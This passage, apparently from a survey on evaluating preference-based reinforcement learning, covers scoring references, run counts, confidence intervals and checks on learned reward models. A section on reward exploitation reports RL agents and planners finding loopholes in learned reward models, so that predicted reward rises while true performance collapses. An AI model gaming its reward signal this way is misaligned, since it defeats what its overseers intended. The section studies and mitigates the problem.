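For example, FB-PbRL, the offline method of Yang and colleagues, earned 787.0 on two-legged walking after learning from 2,000 comparisons. The method it builds on earned 823.6 with true rewards, so the normalised return is 787.0/823.6 = 0.96. On four-legged running, the same calculation gives 575.0/397.4 = 1.45. The reference agent used the rewards only to identify the task, while FB-PbRL also fine-tuned its networks, so the higher score doesn't mean that comparisons are better than the true reward. A fair reference is the same learner given the true reward, with the same amount of training and tuning.

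Scores with different references can't be compared directly. With 1,000 error-free labels on two-legged walking, Metcalf and colleagues report 0.85 for PEBBLE and 1.0 for Preference PPO. PEBBLE is scored against SAC and Preference PPO against PPO, which learns these tasks more slowly, so PEBBLE may be the better agent despite its lower score. Metcalf and colleagues also average over all of training, so an agent that climbs steadily to the reference level in the first half and stays there scores 0.75. It would score 1 if only the final policy counted.

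For robot arms, the success rate reveals failures that the return can hide. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), an arm failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs but still earned a true return of 216, a fifth of the return achieved with the true reward.

Plotting the learned reward against the true one also helps. Ibarz and colleagues did this for Atari games, summing rewards over 25 steps and over 1,000. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge it matched the score poorly, partly because the labeller penalised dying and the game's score does not.

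### How many runs a conclusion needs

Runs of the same program can end very differently. Suppose that eight runs reach success rates of 0, 10, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100%. Their mean is 66%. B-Pref reports the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Here it is 81%. A single outlier can't distort it much, but in this example it leaves out the two runs that failed. B-Pref's appendix adds the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target score, which includes failed runs. With a target of 100%, the gap is 34 points.

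A confidence interval shows how far such an average might move with new runs. The bootstrap method draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the average covers several tasks, the method redraws each task's runs separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends this method but finds that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also prefers the bootstrap by default, but suggests Student's t, which gives tighter intervals from few runs, when the scores are close enough to a normal distribution.

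The RIME experiments show how little can be concluded from a few runs. Cheng and colleagues tested three methods on the hammer task with an error-free teacher, running each method five times. The last column below is a t interval calculated from their published figures.

| Method | Success rate, mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 37 ± 45 | −18 to 93 |
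| RIME | 56 ± 27 | 22 to 90 |
| MRN | 67 ± 40 | 18 to 117 |

Two of the intervals include impossible success rates, which suggests that the runs are far from normally distributed. PEBBLE's standard deviation is close to the largest possible for its mean, so most of its runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. RIME leads PEBBLE by 18.5 points, with a standard error of 23.5. If the spreads stayed the same, each method would need about 32 runs for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Five runs are too few to rank the methods or to show that RIME's filter is harmless on this task.

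Spreads this wide are common on the robot arm. On the sweeping task, Li and colleagues report a return of 850 ± 934 for PEBBLE with 10% uniform errors.

Testing many methods on many tasks makes false positives more likely. If no real differences exist, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares its method with four others and uses a threshold of 0.0125, which is 0.05 divided by four. It also plots all five runs individually, so readers can see whether a single run skewed the average.

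In a preregistered test with ten runs, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that learning from comparisons was less sensitive to its settings than PPO on one task and more sensitive on the other. This did not support the paper's earlier sweep, with three runs per setting, which had suggested that learning from comparisons was less sensitive than the alternatives.

### Checks that need no true reward

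The easiest check is to keep some labels out of training and count how often the reward model predicts them correctly. With 100 such labels and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points. Even a perfect reward model would score only 90% if the teacher mislabels a tenth of the queries. Low accuracy can also mean that no per-step reward fits the teacher's answers, in which case more training won't help.

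The held-out queries need to come from the current policy. One of Bakshi and Bose's reward models correctly predicted 88% of held-out labels on recorded behaviour. But its scores for the action sequences the robot was choosing between had a correlation of 0.07 with the true returns. If both quantities are normally distributed, the model put only about 52% of pairs of these sequences in the right order.

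Disagreement within the ensemble is a useful warning, but networks trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the disagreement among five networks understated the actual error by a factor of up to 2.8.

A researcher can also sort recent clips by predicted reward and watch the top twenty. A high score for an arm resting in a corner of its workspace is clear evidence of a fault. The researcher can also watch some low-rated clips, because the reward model may undervalue good behaviour. This check can't find faults the agent hasn't discovered yet, and a one-second clip may not show a slow failure. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which explored ways to inspect reward models, warns that such methods can create a false sense of security.

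The most direct test bypasses the reward model and has a person compare whole episodes from the final policy with episodes from an earlier version or another method, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the person prefers the final policy in 32 of 50 pairs, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 51% to 77%. The original teacher can best judge whether the agent learned what they wanted, while a second person may notice that the teacher misunderstood the task. Even if the final policy wins, both policies may be poor. The test can also miss rare failures, since sixty episodes without an accident are still compatible with an accident rate of 5%.

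### When the agent exploits the learned reward

To test for reward exploitation, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine Atari games, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent, trained on a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still changing, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. It found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, similar failures were temporary, because once the agent used a loophole often, it appeared in the queries and the labels corrected the reward model. PEBBLE loses this protection once its feedback budget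 runs out.

McKinney and colleagues repeated the test with SAC on a simulated cheetah. They varied how long the original agent trained between queries, from 1 to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of labels constant. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent supplies mostly clips of good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour every new agent starts with.

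In a small two-room environment, using an ensemble of five networks eliminated these failures. With a single network, almost as many new agents did much worse as did better. The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so the usual score would not have shown the difference.

Bakshi and Bose provide the clearest recent evidence from control tasks. Their robots plan instead of following a learned policy. At every step, the planner simulates 256 short action sequences, all variations on what a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour would do. It scores them with the reward model and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A *temperature* setting controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring sequences. The planner uses the true simulator, so it predicts the effects of its actions without error. The table gives true returns over 10 to 20 runs.

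| Task and labels | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 scripted labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

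In every row, searching harder for a high learned reward lowered the true return. On the hopper, searching hard lowered the true return even when the search used the true reward, so the reward model accounts for only part of the drop there. On a window-opening task, search helped with every label budget, so search does not always exploit errors in the learned reward.

The human labels for the drawer task were accurate by the usual standard, but they didn't show which of two nearly identical movements was better, and the robot needed that information. The labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person decided, and the reward model predicted 97% of held-out labels. In 55 of the 300 pairs, however, the person couldn't tell which movement was better. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when given the true order for all 300 pairs, but never when given the true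 order for only the decided pairs. Ties did little harm in B-Pref's scripted tests, but that result may not carry over to tasks that need precise movements.

Labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 scripted drawer labels came from the planner's episodes, hard search achieved a return of 834 instead of 504. Also subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the score raised the return to 975, higher than the copied policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar idea to repair programmed rewards. Its method collects comparisons between the agent trained on the reward and a trusted reference policy, then corrects the reward only for steps where it was too high.

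### Symptoms and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops after the exploration phase | A new critic learns from a reward model with few or wrong labels | Repeat with error-free scripted labels, then with a warm start |
| Learned reward rises while behaviour gets worse | The agent exploits the reward model, or the model's scale has changed | Score old and new clips with the same reward model, and have the teacher compare them |
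| Many labels are ties | The clips are too alike, too short or hard to see | Watch the tied pairs, then draw clips from more episodes or lengthen them |
| Results collapse when the error rate changes | The method depends on a known error rate or on extra labels | Vary the error rate with a fixed budget, then the budget with a fixed error rate |
| Held-out accuracy is high but behaviour is poor | The held-out clips don't resemble current behaviour | Label new pairs from the current policy |
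| The agent does well but new agents fail on its reward model | The labels cover too little poor or unusual behaviour | Add labels on early clips and retrain several new agents |

The second test needs a single reward model, because two versions may score the same behaviour on different scales.

Performance can collapse suddenly as the teacher's error rate rises. With 10,000 labels on the button task, RIME succeeded in 99.9% of attempts at an error rate of 10%, 92.2% at 20%, and only 38.8% at 30%. Testing only up to 20% would have made the method look almost immune to errors.

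### What makes comparisons between papers unfair

Papers often allow very different numbers of labels for the same task. For two-legged walking, *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows 100 labels and *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) allows up to 4,000. *PB²* (2025) mostly avoids the Meta-world arm tasks because they often need 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which it describes as unrealistic for people. Equal label counts can also hide unequal effort, because a person has to watch two clips to compare them but only one to give a rating.

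The numbers after the ± sign also need checking, because *Boosting Robustness* reports standard errors, while most of the papers above report standard deviations. RIME's 56 ± 27 on the hammer task would become 56 ± 12 if the same results were reported with a standard error.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuning substantially improved published offline methods and changed their ranking. It suggests 25 to 50 trials per method as a practical compromise and recommends that papers report how they searched for settings. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning on one set of environments and comparing methods on another. B-Pref tuned every algorithm separately for each task. Tuning is a special concern in preference-based learning because researchers who choose settings by true return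 use information that a project with a human teacher would not have.

A robustness claim based on one type of error is equally fragile, as RIME's failures under feature-dependent errors show.

Offline algorithms have a "survival instinct" that keeps them close to the recorded behaviour and can make the reward almost irrelevant. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) showed that on many benchmark datasets agents perform well with rewards that are zero everywhere, or even with the true rewards reversed.

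*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures how much a dataset depends on its reward. It compares the score with the true reward, $G$, to the scores of three uninformative baselines: a constant reward, a zero reward and a random baseline. With $B_{\max}$ and $B_{\min}$ as the best and worst of these, the degradation is

$$\frac{\max(G-B_{\max},\,0)}{G-B_{\min}}\times 100\%$$

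If the true reward leads to a score of 80 and the baselines score 75, 70 and 20, the degradation is (80 − 75)/(80 − 20), or 8%. This is below the paper's threshold of 20%, so the dataset is a poor test of reward learning. Baselines of 30, 25 and 10 would give 71%. Degradation is low for datasets of pure expert behaviour and high for mazes with randomly placed goals.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects recordings from which agents can't learn the task when rewards are random or constant. For other datasets, a zero-reward test like the one for OPRIDE shows how much of the score the labels can explain.
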